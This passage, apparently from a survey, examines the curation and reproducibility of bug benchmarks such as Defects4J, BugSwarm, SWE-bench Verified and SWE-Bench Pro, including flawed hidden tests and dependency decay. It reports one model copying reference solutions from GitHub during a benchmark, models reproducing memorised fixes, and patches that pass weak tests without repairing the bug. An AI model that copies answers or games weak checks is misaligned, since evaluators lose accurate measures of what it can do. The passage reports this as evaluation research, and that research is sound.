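A triggering test doesn't fully solve the problem, because a test for a new feature also fails before the commit and passes after it. One report in the study, filed as a bug against the search library Lucene, led to a new versioning mechanism. If the commit for a report like that included a test, it could pass every automatic check in the Defects4J procedure. A person has to read the report to notice, which is a good reason for the manual review of all remaining reports in Bugs.jar.

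The 33.8% figure depends on what counts as a bug, though. Herzig and colleagues counted excessive use of time or memory as a request for improvement if an inefficient algorithm caused it. For example, they reclassified a report that a program used too much memory when it fetched large tables from an Oracle database. They reasoned that the program contained no defect, but a user whose server ran out of memory might still call the problem a bug.

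### The defects that remain scarce

The same kinds of bug are scarce across many suites. Of the 151 defect datasets that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, only 7% contain concurrency bugs and 22% contain performance bugs. Only one dataset covers the software in internet-connected devices, and two cover databases.

These figures count datasets, so they don't show what share of the bugs are concurrency bugs. There is also no reliable figure for the share in the world's software. But the way the concurrency datasets were built suggests that the ordinary methods don't supply enough of these bugs. JaConTeBe wrote tests by hand for concurrency bugs in real Java projects, RADBench searched bug trackers by hand, and RaceBench planted its bugs. Manual work keeps datasets small, with a median of 298 entries for manually collected datasets and 1,158 for automatically collected ones.

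Zhu and colleagues also point out that datasets mined from automatic builds leave out bugs that developers catch before committing code and bugs that appear only when a system is in use, which is when AI incidents occur.

### When a skewed suite is good enough

A suite like Defects4J is still fit for controlled experiments, which are its main purpose. If two repair tools attempt the same 854 bugs and one fixes twice as many, it did better on those bugs, however unusual they are. A suite full of failures that appear on one run in 20 would make the comparison less reliable, because the scores would depend partly on luck.

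A result from a bug suite may not hold for bugs in general. Suppose tool A repairs 40% of ordinary logic bugs and no timing bugs, while tool B repairs 30% of the logic bugs and 20% of the timing bugs. On a suite that contains only logic bugs, A repairs more bugs than B, 40% to 30%. In a program where half the bugs are logic bugs and half are timing bugs, B repairs more, 25% to 20%. The experiment on the suite was sound, but it could not have predicted this reversal because the suite contained no timing bugs.

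Using a suite to estimate frequencies is even riskier. Durieux and Abreu cite an average patch size of four lines in Defects4J and calculate an average of 1,026 in BugSwarm. Neither average is a good estimate of how much code a typical repair changes, because people trimmed the Defects4J patches by hand and a few enormous commits inflate the BugSwarm figure. More than half of BugSwarm's artifacts involve 20 changed lines or fewer.

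## Do results on a curated suite hold outside it?

Real bugs take a lot of work to collect, so it helps to know whether artificial ones would serve as well. The usual substitutes are mutants, which are copies of a working program that each contain one small change made automatically. A tool might swap `>=` for `>`, replace a constant or delete a statement. Such a tool could easily have produced the bug in the web shop's delivery fee.

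Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared about 230,000 mutants with the first 357 bugs in Defects4J. They reasoned that if mutants are a good substitute, a test suite that gets better at finding real faults should also get better at finding mutants. For each bug, they counted how many mutants the developers' tests detected with and without the test that triggers the bug. If that test exposed at least one extra mutant, they treated the bug as coupled to mutants.

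This held for 262 of the bugs (73%) and failed for the other 95 (27%). Math-70 was one of the 95, because the usual mutation tools don't drop an argument from a method call. Just and colleagues thought that better tools could imitate 32 of the 95, including Math-70. They saw no suitable kind of small change for the remaining 63. In 37 of those, the developers had rewritten or modified a faulty algorithm. Another of the 63 had the condition `u * v == 0`, meant to check whether either number is zero. Two nonzero numbers can also satisfy it, since 65,536 × 65,536 overflows a 32-bit integer and wraps around to 0.

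The 73% figure somewhat overstates the link between mutants and real faults. Some triggering tests exposed many new mutants because they ran code that no other test had reached. Among the tests that reached no new code, only 59% exposed any new mutants. The later *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) measured how strongly 32,002 mutants were coupled to 144 real faults. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, and only a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault.

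Mutants are still useful for comparing sets of tests. In the 2014 experiment, tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even when they ran the same code. Mutants are less reliable for comparing fault localization tools. In their 2018 paper on users' and developers' tests, Just and colleagues cited earlier findings that the best tool on artificial faults is not the best on real ones, and that most differences between the tools nearly vanish on real faults. So the realism filter is worth the effort for at least some purposes, although a real, reproducible bug can still give a misleading result.

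### Patches that pass without repairing anything

A repair tool usually counts as successful when its patch makes every test pass. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, Martinez, Durieux and colleagues (2016) examined whether such patches were correct. They ran three tools on 224 Defects4J bugs. jGenProg rearranges code already in the program, Nopol changes or adds conditions, and jKali can only delete or skip code. The tools produced 84 patches for 47 of the bugs, and every patch passed all the tests.

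The researchers then spent more than ten days reading the patches. They judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect, and lacked the expertise to decide on the other 12. Patches passed the tests for 47 of the 224 bugs (21%), but the patches judged correct covered only nine bugs (4%). Only one person judged each patch, so some judgements may be wrong. Even if all 12 undecided patches were correct, nearly three-quarters of the 84 would still be incorrect.

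Math-8 is a good example. The bug is in a method that draws a random sample and returns it as an array, and it could crash when the sampled values had different types. The method ends like this:

```java
for (int i = 0; i < sampleSize; i++) {
    out[i] = sample();
}
return out;
```

The tool jKali deleted the middle line. The method now samples nothing, so it returns an array of empty entries instead of crashing. The triggering test passes because it checks only that the array has one entry.

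Martinez and colleagues included jKali mainly to find weak tests. If deleting code makes every test pass, the tests probably check too little of what that code was meant to do. This was true of most of jKali's 22 patches, only one of which was clearly correct.

jGenProg did better on Math-70. It found a call elsewhere in the same class that included the missing `f` and copied it, which produced a patch identical to the developers' fix. But both bugs had passed the same reproducibility filter, and scoring by the tests alone would count both patches as repairs.

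### Tests written with the answer in hand

Rafi and colleagues showed that most triggering tests in Defects4J date from after the bug report. To measure how much difference this makes, Just and colleagues (2018) turned the original user's report into a triggering test for each of 100 bugs. Developers had adopted only 20% of the users' tests unchanged. The developers' own tests generally checked results more strictly and ran less irrelevant code.

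In Lang-6, a user reported that a text-handling routine crashed on one emoji. The developer kept that example and added three more characters of the same kind. Extra examples like these can help a tool distinguish a general fix from one that handles only that one input.

Six fault localization tools did consistently worse with the users' tests. The share of bugs for which they ranked a faulty statement near the top fell by 5–14%. The researchers also ran two repair tools on 18 bugs, only one of which both tools attempted. The tools produced 12 correct patches with the developers' tests and five with the users' tests. All five were for bugs where the developer had adopted the user's test unchanged.

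The reason is easy to see in Math-3, a bug in a method that multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the products. It failed when there was only one pair. The developer's test compared the result with `a[0] * b[0]`, while the user's test compared it with 1, the right answer for the user's particular numbers. A repair tool called ACS produced a different patch from each:

```java
if (len == 1) { return a[0] * b[0]; }   // from the developer's test
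if (len == 1) { return 1; }             // from the user's test
```

The developer's test practically contained the fix.

However, the drop from 12 to five probably overstates the average effect. Just and colleagues chose bugs that the tools had already patched using the developers' tests, so the experiment had little chance of finding a bug that a tool could repair only with the user's test. With 18 bugs, the size of the effect is also uncertain, but its direction is convincing because the cause is visible in the patches.

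The study also found that the tests that don't trigger the bug can reflect what developers learned after it was reported. For seven of the 100 bugs, at least one of the project's old tests passed on the faulty program and failed on the repaired one. The developers had written the wrong behaviour into the test and had to correct it along with the code. A tool run at the time of the report would have had a test that contradicted the report. Defects4J removes this conflict by using the tests from the fixed version.

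### Repair tools away from Defects4J

If researchers develop and evaluate tools on the same bugs for years, the tools may come to suit those bugs better than others. *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* (Durieux and Martinez, 2019) reviewed 24 Java repair tools and found that researchers had tested 22 of them on Defects4J. Two of the tools would not run on anything else.

They then ran 11 tools on five suites, which took 314 days of computing time. Two of the suites contain small programs. QuixBugs has 40 short algorithms with one-line bugs, and IntroClassJava has student exercises.

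| Suite | Bugs | Bugs patched by at least one tool | Attempts that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 395 | 47% | 21% |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 30% | 4% |
| IntroClassJava | 297 | 21% | 1% |
| Bugs.jar | 1,158 | 15% | 65% |
| BEARS | 251 | 10% | 53% |

All 11 tools patched a larger share of bugs in Defects4J than in the other four suites combined. The gap with Bugs.jar is surprising because its builders followed the Defects4J procedure closely. These figures count patches that passed the tests, and the researchers did not check whether they were correct.

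Durieux and Martinez thought the most likely explanation was technical. The tools' developers had probably fixed the problems they met on Defects4J but never met the ones that arise elsewhere. The error rates partly support this, but errors can't be the whole explanation. When attempts that ended in an error are excluded, the tools produced a patch in 16% of the remaining attempts on Defects4J and in 4–7% on each of the other suites.

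Another possible cause is the manual isolation of fixes. In Closure-51, the developers' repair added the method `isNegativeZero`. The Defects4J version of the faulty program already contains that method, so a tool that builds patches from existing code starts with part of the fix. The suites may also contain different kinds of bugs. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations, and a researcher who wants to know how a tool will perform on new software would be wise to test it on more than one suite.

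### SWE-bench and the tests that models never see

Language models have largely replaced these repair tools, and SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known suite for testing them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. Each task pairs an issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the pull request that resolved it. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch. Hidden tests then grade the patch. Some are triggering tests, like those in Defects4J. Others pass both before and after the developers' fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything.

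This arrangement removes one kind of hindsight, because the model starts from a written report, much as a developer does, and never sees the triggering test. But the model's patch is still judged by a test that the developers wrote for their own fix, so a correct patch can fail if the test depends on a detail that the report doesn't mention.

OpenAI organised a human review after finding cases like this, as well as vague issues and tests that failed because of the computer's set-up. Three software engineers independently examined each of 1,699 tasks. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI companies routinely reported their models' scores on it.

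By early 2026 those scores had almost stopped rising, going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI therefore looked again at 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the company concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws:

| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
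| The tests check for features that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. A model that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails at the import, before the tests check anything. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers' pull request resolved three issues. The model is given only one, but the tests cover all three.

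The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a strong model struggled with them, so it is not an estimate for the whole suite. It represents 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the audit could not count flaws in the tasks it left out. Nine months later, Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to examine all 500 and flagged 23% for overly strict tests. This confirmation from two university researchers is useful because OpenAI sells models that such benchmarks rank.

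Some hidden tests are too weak instead, as in Math-8. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, which wrote stronger tests and applied them to the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified. About 20% of the patches that had passed the original tests failed the new ones, and all 30 entries changed rank. The models are far more capable than jKali, but they can still get credit for wrong patches when the tests are weak.

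### Fixes that models already know

The fixes in SWE-bench and the projects they come from are public, so a language model may have been trained on them. To look for evidence of this, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 could vary its questions over 15 turns.

All three models output the original fix or exact details of the task in some cases. Given a fragment of one issue, GPT-5.2 wrote the developers' change, including the method name. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact replacement for a faulty pattern used to check usernames.

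GPT-5 had access to the correct fix while asking questions, so it might have revealed answers. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for this, then reviewed the published ones by hand. It gave no overall rate of memorisation, so the experiment shows memorisation in models from three companies but not how much it raises their scores.

When a test requires an arbitrary detail, a model can pass because it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One was from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and required a new parameter named `edit_only` that the issue didn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared around Django 4.1. A more careful programmer who had never seen the fix would probably have failed.

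A model with internet access can look up solutions it hasn't memorized. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model had copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved in a later benchmark. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

Filtering bugs for realism and reproducibility doesn't prevent a model from having seen them in training. The risk is especially high for public records of real failures, including AI incident reports. Researchers usually respond by collecting new bugs that no model could have seen or by keeping the tasks private, but both make it harder for others to check the results.

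### From Verified to Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects. These tasks are longer, and people wrote a fuller specification for each one. When OpenAI questioned models to check for memorisation, it found fewer and milder signs of it on SWE-Bench Pro than on Verified.

Less than five months later, in July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of all 731). A separate panel of five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so both could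 have missed broken ones.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that specified one space when the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. The article also reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

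Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, released a revised version in October. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. These changes affected 66% of the original tasks, but many of the repairs only corrected the grading set-up, for example by running the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests. Fewer tasks had a specification problem. In 141 tasks, the tests required something the instructions didn't state, and in 15 the tests contradicted the instructions.

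The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, now solves 99.4% of the revised tasks, and the weakest solves 87.2%. If nearly every remaining task is solvable, many earlier failures probably came more from the benchmark than from the models. But near-perfect scores also make the strongest models hard to compare, so the researchers set aside 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

### What the before-and-after check covers

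The main check in a real-bug suite is that the hidden tests fail on the faulty version and pass on the developers' fix. Flawed tasks can pass this check, including tasks whose tests also require an arbitrary function name. The check reliably shows that a failure recurs and that one particular change stops it, but it tries only two programs.

Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. Running the faulty version and the reference fix checks this for only two programs, but a benchmark has to judge any program that somebody might submit. The pylint task is invalid because some correct solutions fail, and Math-8 is invalid because an incorrect solution passes.

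Other uses of a suite may require less. Someone studying how developers repair bugs can use Math-8 safely, since the bug and the fix are both real. Someone testing a localization tool needs to know where the developers made the repair, but doesn't need the tests to recognise every other repair. How good an entry is as evidence depends on the researcher's question, which the filters can't determine.

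### How auditors look for broken tasks

One way to test a task more thoroughly is to have someone else solve it. When Dan and colleagues rewrote an instruction, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, and they accepted the new wording only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This takes a lot of work, and the project's 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing flagged tasks. It also adds only one solution, so another engineer might still make a reasonable choice that fails the tests.

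Using language models is a cheaper way to consider many possible solutions. Aggarwal and Hu gave two models a task's description and its tests, but not the reference fix. Each model had to list what the tests require, judge which requirements a competent developer could infer, and describe a correct fix that would fail the tests. A task counted as too strict only if both models flagged it. On tasks people had already assessed, this method flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones.

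The researchers then had a model loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 failed patches. Of these, 61% passed. Loosened tests can also let bad patches through, so they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. On those tests, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference suggests that many of the rejected patches on flagged tasks were correct, although the true share is probably below 61%.

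Other auditors compare the parts of a task with one another. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which has a model check the instructions, reference solution, grading script and computing environment details for inconsistencies. In one scientific benchmark, the instructions required chemical structures in a standard notation, while the grading script searched for drug names. Several rounds of expert review had missed this mismatch. The benchmark's creators confirmed it along with 11 other defects.

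Tu and colleagues suggest that people who build a benchmark become attached to their own solution and stop noticing the choices they made. That would explain why careful reviewers miss such errors, and it resembles the hindsight in the Defects4J tests. Experts had separately reviewed 50 biology tasks and revised 17 to correct 24 problems. Five models audited all 50 tasks for less than $15 in total and together found 20 of those problems, while the best single model found 13. Many of the models' 383 findings were duplicates or minor, so someone still has to sort through them.

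Running the tasks can reveal more than reading them. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that collects a benchmark's files and inspects each task. The agent found more problems when it could also read records of earlier attempts. Dan and colleagues also used failed attempts. They asked a model whether the solver or the task was at fault for each failure, then had engineers check the cases where it blamed the task. This audit and another, which compared the instructions with the tests and the reference fix, flagged 200 tasks in all. The engineers decided that 45 of them did not have the reported defect.

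In 119 tasks, Dan and colleagues' main repair was to add a missing requirement to the instructions, often an exact message, value or order. This makes the grading fairer without changing the tests, but it also gives the model information that the person reporting a real bug might never have thought to include.

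## Do reproducible bugs stay reproducible?

A bug can pass every check when it enters a suite and fail them a few years later, even if nobody has changed its code. To find out how often this happens, Zhu and Rubio-González re-ran five Java suites in July 2022. They judged each suite by its own reproducibility rule, which is strictest for BugSwarm and loosest for Bugs.jar and BEARS.

| Suite | Age in July 2022 | Artifacts | Still reproducible under the suite's own rule | If the names of the failing tests must match |
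|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | Up to 8 years | 864 | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| BugSwarm | 32 months | 1,795 | 69.0% | 77.3% |
| BEARS | 46 months | 251 | 54.6% | 53.4% |
| GrowingBugs | 15 months | 570 | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| Bugs.jar | 57 months | 1,158 | 26.6% | 26.2% |

Only BugSwarm's result depends much on the choice of rule.

All 835 bugs on Defects4J's active list still reproduced. The 27 failures that lowered its overall rate to 96.9% were all among 29 bugs that the maintainers had already retired. The maintainers specify which version of Java to use, keep the libraries that the programs need on their own server, and supply a script for checking the bugs. GrowingBugs runs on the same framework, but its builders did not add the libraries for their new bugs to that server. After 15 months, 400 of the 570 bugs no longer reproduced.

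Some programs appear in two suites, which helps to separate the effect of the packaging from that of the program. All 112 Defects4J bugs from JacksonDatabind reproduced, compared with 12 of the 39 that GrowingBugs took from the same project. For another library, Byte Buddy, the figures were 351 of 361 in BugSwarm and none of five in BEARS. The suites contain different bugs, but differences between the bugs seem unlikely to explain gaps this large.

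The low figures describe what a user gets from a fresh download, since Zhu and Rubio-González did not try to fix individual artifacts at this stage. They ran Bugs.jar and BEARS on Java 8 because neither suite names a version, but 242 of the artifacts needed an older one. To check whether this caused the failures, they tried again on a machine with the older versions. The artifacts still failed because the old software could no longer download its libraries.

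### Thirteen months with BugSwarm

Zhu and Rubio-González tested the 1,795 BugSwarm artifacts 36 times over 13 months, about once every 12 days, to see when artifacts broke and whether repairs lasted, which a single re-run can't show. They repaired what they could along the way. In that time, 1,124 artifacts (62.6%) broke at least once and 275 (15.3%) broke more than once. The breakage came in bursts, with a median of 14 newly broken artifacts per round and a maximum of 379.

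BugSwarm's builders had hoped that Docker images would prevent such breakage, but the images did not contain everything. Each time somebody ran an artifact, its build script went out to the internet for libraries and tools, and the internet had changed. Three people independently inspected all 1,606 breakages and found 11 causes. They wrote patches for ten of them:

| What had changed | Repair | Times applied | Share |
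|---|---|---|---|
| Servers stopped accepting an old encryption protocol used by Maven, a build tool | Use a newer protocol | 730 | 24.8% |
| Unofficial archives of Ubuntu packages disappeared | Stop asking for them, since the builds didn't need them | 679 | 23.0% |
| The packages for an old Ubuntu release moved | Use the new address | 392 | 13.3% |
| The main Java library server began to refuse unencrypted requests | Request an encrypted connection | 339 | 11.5% |
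| A private server with a particular version of Java closed | Download it from the official source | 316 | 10.7% |
| Five smaller changes, such as a moved installer | Correct the address or fix the version | 492 | 16.7% |

These changes are unrelated to the bugs. If Math-70 had been packaged this way, its missing `f` would still be a bug, but nobody could build the program to reproduce it.

A script applied the ten patches 2,948 times to 1,055 artifacts, 868 of which needed more than one patch. The other 69 broken artifacts stayed unpatched because they had unexpected test failures, from causes such as an expired access key. The repairs didn't last. BugSwarm had adopted all of them by July 2022, but only 69% of its artifacts reproduced at that point.

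### Why ten runs did not protect Bugs.jar

Bugs.jar ran every candidate ten times in 2017, more than BugSwarm or BEARS did, but it came last in the 2022 comparison. Repeated runs guard against flakiness, but not against the decay that affected Bugs.jar.

A flaky test gives different results from run to run even in an unchanged environment. An artifact decays when a change in its environment makes it fail on every later run. Ten runs in the same week use the same servers and protocols, so an artifact that depends on a server due to close next year will pass all ten. Detecting decay requires running the artifact again later.

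In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated SWE-bench evaluations agreed with one another and with the archived verdicts. They re-ran the evaluations behind 1,929 verdicts on patches written by a coding agent, six times each, with very little processing power in three of the runs. Only two evaluations gave mixed results under normal conditions. In another 23 (1.2%), all six runs agreed with one another but not with the archive. Seven of these disagreements followed a revision of the list of required tests. Nine were caused by the experiment, because the evaluations needed a web page that the researchers' sealed containers couldn't reach. The last seven remain unexplained and did not recur on a second machine. SWE-bench verdicts reproduced well in this test, but checking only that repeated runs agreed would have missed the 23 disagreements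 with the archive.

The two problems can be hard to tell apart. Tests for one BugSwarm artifact, from the Apache Dubbo project, failed in two consecutive rounds while a remote service was down, which would have looked like decay to anyone who checked only during those weeks. The tests passed again once the service returned.

### Saving the libraries and cutting the connection

Since so many breakages began with a failed download, Zhu and Rubio-González tried storing the downloads inside the Docker images, which is called dependency caching. They cached all 1,700 artifacts that worked after patching, and the images grew by only 5.1% on average. In 20 rounds of tests over the next eight months, 82% to 87% of the cached artifacts reproduced without further repairs. Most of the rest still fetched something the caching had missed.

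The researchers then disconnected the artifacts from the internet. At first only 920 of the 1,700 worked offline, but a few general repairs raised this to 1,257. Among those 1,257, reproducibility stayed at 95% or higher for all eight months and was 96.8% in the last round. The failures the researchers inspected were timeouts in two projects.

This is a strong result, but it covers only artifacts that had already run successfully offline. The 96.8% that reproduced in the last round amount to about 1,217 artifacts, or 68% of the 1,795 that the study began with. Many of the other cached artifacts also reproduced, but only with an internet connection. In 80 of them, the tests themselves used the internet, and running those tests offline would require building a stand-in for the remote service.

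The BugSwarm team has since adopted the idea and now lists a "Cacher" as one of BugSwarm's three main components. A project poster reports reproducibility above 95% since the change.

Later builders of bug suites treated flakiness and decay as separate problems from the start. *GitBug-Actions* (2023) describes a tool that saves the complete container after a successful run and then repeats the tests several times. *GitBug-Java* (Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus, 2024) used this tool to collect Java bugs fixed in 2023, and saved a working environment for 341 of 348 candidates. Some of the other seven failed because a library had disappeared after the bugs were collected but before they were packaged, even though the process had begun only in November 2023.

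They then ran each bug five times without internet access and kept those with identical results. This removed 100 candidates that were flaky or unable to run offline, and 13 more failed because of Docker problems. After a manual review, 199 bugs remained. The stricter filter should make the suite last longer, but it removed nearly a third of the saved bugs. It also tends to exclude bugs from programs whose tests connect to other computers, which are already scarce in the older suites.

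Sealing an artifact can also make its oracle unfairly reject patches. Ding and colleagues rebuilt a type of cache that holds only the libraries needed by the developers' fix. They tested it on 11 tasks chosen because the fix changed a library version. The developers' fix always passed, but 6 of 15 alternative patches that the benchmark had accepted failed. In one task, patches from three models used a library version that the developers had not used, and the program couldn't download it offline. All six patches passed once the researchers supplied the missing libraries. The sample was chosen to find such cases, so the 40% failure rate doesn't show how common they are. Still, a before-and-after check on a sealed artifact would not reveal the problem, because it runs only the two versions whose libraries were saved.

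### Decay in Python, quantum programs and agent tasks

The 2023 audit covered only Java, but later work has found the same problem in Python. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) had to leave out 120 of the 501 real bugs in the BugsInPy suite because they failed one of its reproduction checks, and another 39 because they lacked libraries needed for development.

Ohto, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reproducibility of Quantum Software Defect Datasets*, repeated the audit on Bugs4Q, a suite of bugs in programs for quantum computers. The programs depend on Qiskit, a library that changes quickly. They tested 37 bugs on 21 versions of Qiskit, 30 times each, and counted a bug as reproduced only if the failure had the cause given in the original report, which is a stricter rule than any of the Java suites use. The share of bugs that reproduced fell from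 62.2% with the May 2022 version to 16.2% with the latest version in April 2026.

The researchers recreated the old set-ups afterwards, so someone installing the 2022 version today would also get roughly 62.2%. The drop to 16.2% affects people who want the bugs to run on current software, perhaps because their own tool requires it.

Repairs were also harder than in BugSwarm, where the patches did not change the programs' source code. Only 4.6% of the Bugs4Q failures could be fixed by changing library versions. In 82%, the program called parts of Qiskit that had moved or disappeared, so Ohto and colleagues had to edit it by hand. In their repaired suite, 78.4% of the bugs fail before the fix and pass after it on the April 2026 version, but only 59.5% fail for the original reason. The choice between these two criteria changes the result by 19 points here but made little difference in the Java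 audit.

Some of the bugs may be gone for good. In one, the programmer left out a step in a calculation, but newer versions of Qiskit carry out that step automatically, so the mistake no longer causes a failure.

Tasks for AI agents can decay within months. Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and its makers reviewed them extensively before release. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that 28 needed repair, 12 of them because packages, websites or other outside resources had since changed. One of the 12 had become too easy because a broken build left the grading program without the correct answer, so it accepted wrong ones. A user watching for error messages would have missed the problem. After the repair, the average pass rate on that task fell from 53% to 37%.

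The cheaper language models that Buchanan and colleagues tried as auditors often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. Rerunning the reference solution was more reliable. But one audit may not find everything. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of language models, lists nine Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that the models' developers repaired for the same kind of drift, and only four of them are among the 12. The two teams used different set-ups and probably worked at different times, which may be enough to explain the mismatch.

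### Reproducible when, and by what rule?

Even Defects4J looks worse under a different rule. Just and colleagues recommend running its bugs through their own commands, but many repair tools compile the program and run the tests directly, which is faster. Krafczyk and Schmid (2026), in *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard*, tested version 2.0 that way. They ran each test alone as well as with the others, because repair tools often run only some of the tests, and they repeated the whole procedure 20 times. They concluded that 180 of the 835 bugs (21.6%) were unsuitable for such experiments:

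| Problem | Bugs |
|---|---|
| A test gave one result alone and another with the full set | 126 |
| The program would not compile | 26 |
| Results varied between rounds | 23 |
| The failing tests were not the ones on record | 5 |

One bug showed its flakiness only after 13 rounds. Math-70 is among the 23 flaky bugs, though `testMath369` is not necessarily the cause. In several Commons Math bugs, the unstable test checked the calculation of averages.

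These results don't mean that Defects4J decayed after 2022. Krafczyk and Schmid used Java 8, as the 2022 audit did, and the programs that failed to compile do compile with Defects4J's own commands. All 835 bugs are reproducible under the maintainers' rule, and 655 are under the stricter one. The figure of 655 matters more to someone building a repair tool.

A claim that a suite is reproducible therefore needs to state when it was tested and what counted as reproducing a bug. Ohto and colleagues advise researchers to report when they ran an experiment, which library versions they used, which artifacts failed to reproduce and any changes they made to get the others working. Suite makers can help by recording the exact versions at the outset, as *SWE-rebench* (2025) does after the first successful set-up of each task. Buchanan and colleagues also want every change to a benchmark to be publicly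 documented in a numbered release.

Defects4J already does much of this. Just and colleagues keep a file that lists each retired bug, the version in which it left the active list, and the reason. They never renumber the remaining bugs, so "Math-70" in an old paper still refers to the same bug. They have also moved the suite from Java 7 to Java 8 and then to Java 11, rechecking the bugs on the new version. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that most defect datasets receive no updates after release, so later users must rely mostly on the builders' own runs, however old.

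## What happened when the method was applied to deep-learning faults?

In deep learning, a programmer writes code that defines a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by working through examples. A deep-learning fault is a mistake in designing or training the network. Several research groups have built tools to locate and repair these faults and, like Java researchers before them, collected real ones to test the tools on. Of the 14 machine-learning datasets in Zhu and colleagues' survey, seven cover applications of this kind, and the rest cover the toolkits and compilers beneath them.

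Some deep-learning faults are as plain as Math-70. A programmer asked on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, why a network trained on toxicity data predicted zero whenever the right answer was negative. The last layer applied a function called ReLU, which turns any number x into max(0, x), so the network could never output anything below zero. In other cases the only symptom is that the network is less accurate than its programmer hoped. Lower accuracy than hoped is a poor oracle, because nobody knows exactly what score the correct program should get.

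### Collecting 100 faults by hand

Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022), in *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems*, set out to collect 100 faults from programs that use TensorFlow or Keras, two popular toolkits for building neural networks. They took candidates for their suite, Defects4ML, from earlier studies, GitHub and Stack Overflow, and checked them by hand. They reproduced 62 of 1,777 GitHub bugs (3.5%) and 38 of 1,296 Stack Overflow posts (2.9%). These rates understate how many bugs could be reproduced, because the team also excluded bugs unrelated to machine learning and programs in Python versions older than 3.6.

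The main obstacles were missing libraries and missing data. Many projects didn't list the library versions they needed, so Morovati and colleagues worked them out from dates. A change made before 6 March 2018, for example, can't have relied on the version of Keras that came out that day. The version matters because about 26% of TensorFlow's operations changed between versions 1.10 and 2.0.

Stack Overflow posts usually contain only a fragment of a program, so the team filled in the rest with default settings. If a post didn't describe its data, they tried well-known datasets and kept the bug only if the reported problem appeared.

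Developers had supplied usable tests for only 10 of the GitHub bugs, and none of the Stack Overflow posts included one. For the rest, the evidence that a fix worked was the developer's commit message or the asker's acceptance of an answer. Morovati and colleagues therefore wrote their own tests. Because a network's accuracy varies between training runs, the tests for bugs that affected accuracy mostly train each version ten times and check whether the average falls within a set range.

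### Four criteria for a real fault

In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) audited Defects4ML and four other suites. The figures here come from the 20 October 2026 version, because earlier versions give different percentages.

The oldest of the other four, TFBugs2018, came from a study of bugs in TensorFlow programs. DeepLocalize and DeepFD each accompany a fault localization tool of the same name. SFData accompanies a tool that repairs tensor shape faults. A tensor is a grid of numbers, and a shape fault occurs when one part of a program passes another a grid with the wrong dimensions, which typically crashes the program.

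Only these five remained from a search that found 16 promising papers. Most of the others lacked fixed versions or information on where their faults came from. gDefects4DL, a suite of 64 bugs, was unavailable because its two links were dead.

Jahangirova and colleagues noticed that the makers of bug suites seldom define "real", though in practice they take real bugs and their fixes from the records of actual development. From this they derived two criteria about code, and they added two about data:

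1. The faulty code in the suite matches the code in the original post or commit.
2. The fix in the suite matches the original fix.
3. The training data match the data in the source.
4. The training data are realistic.

One fault in DeepFD's suite fails the first criterion because the faulty program isn't the one that the person asked about. The question was about a network with nine outputs, but the suite's version has 3,557, reads a different column of the data and measures its errors differently.

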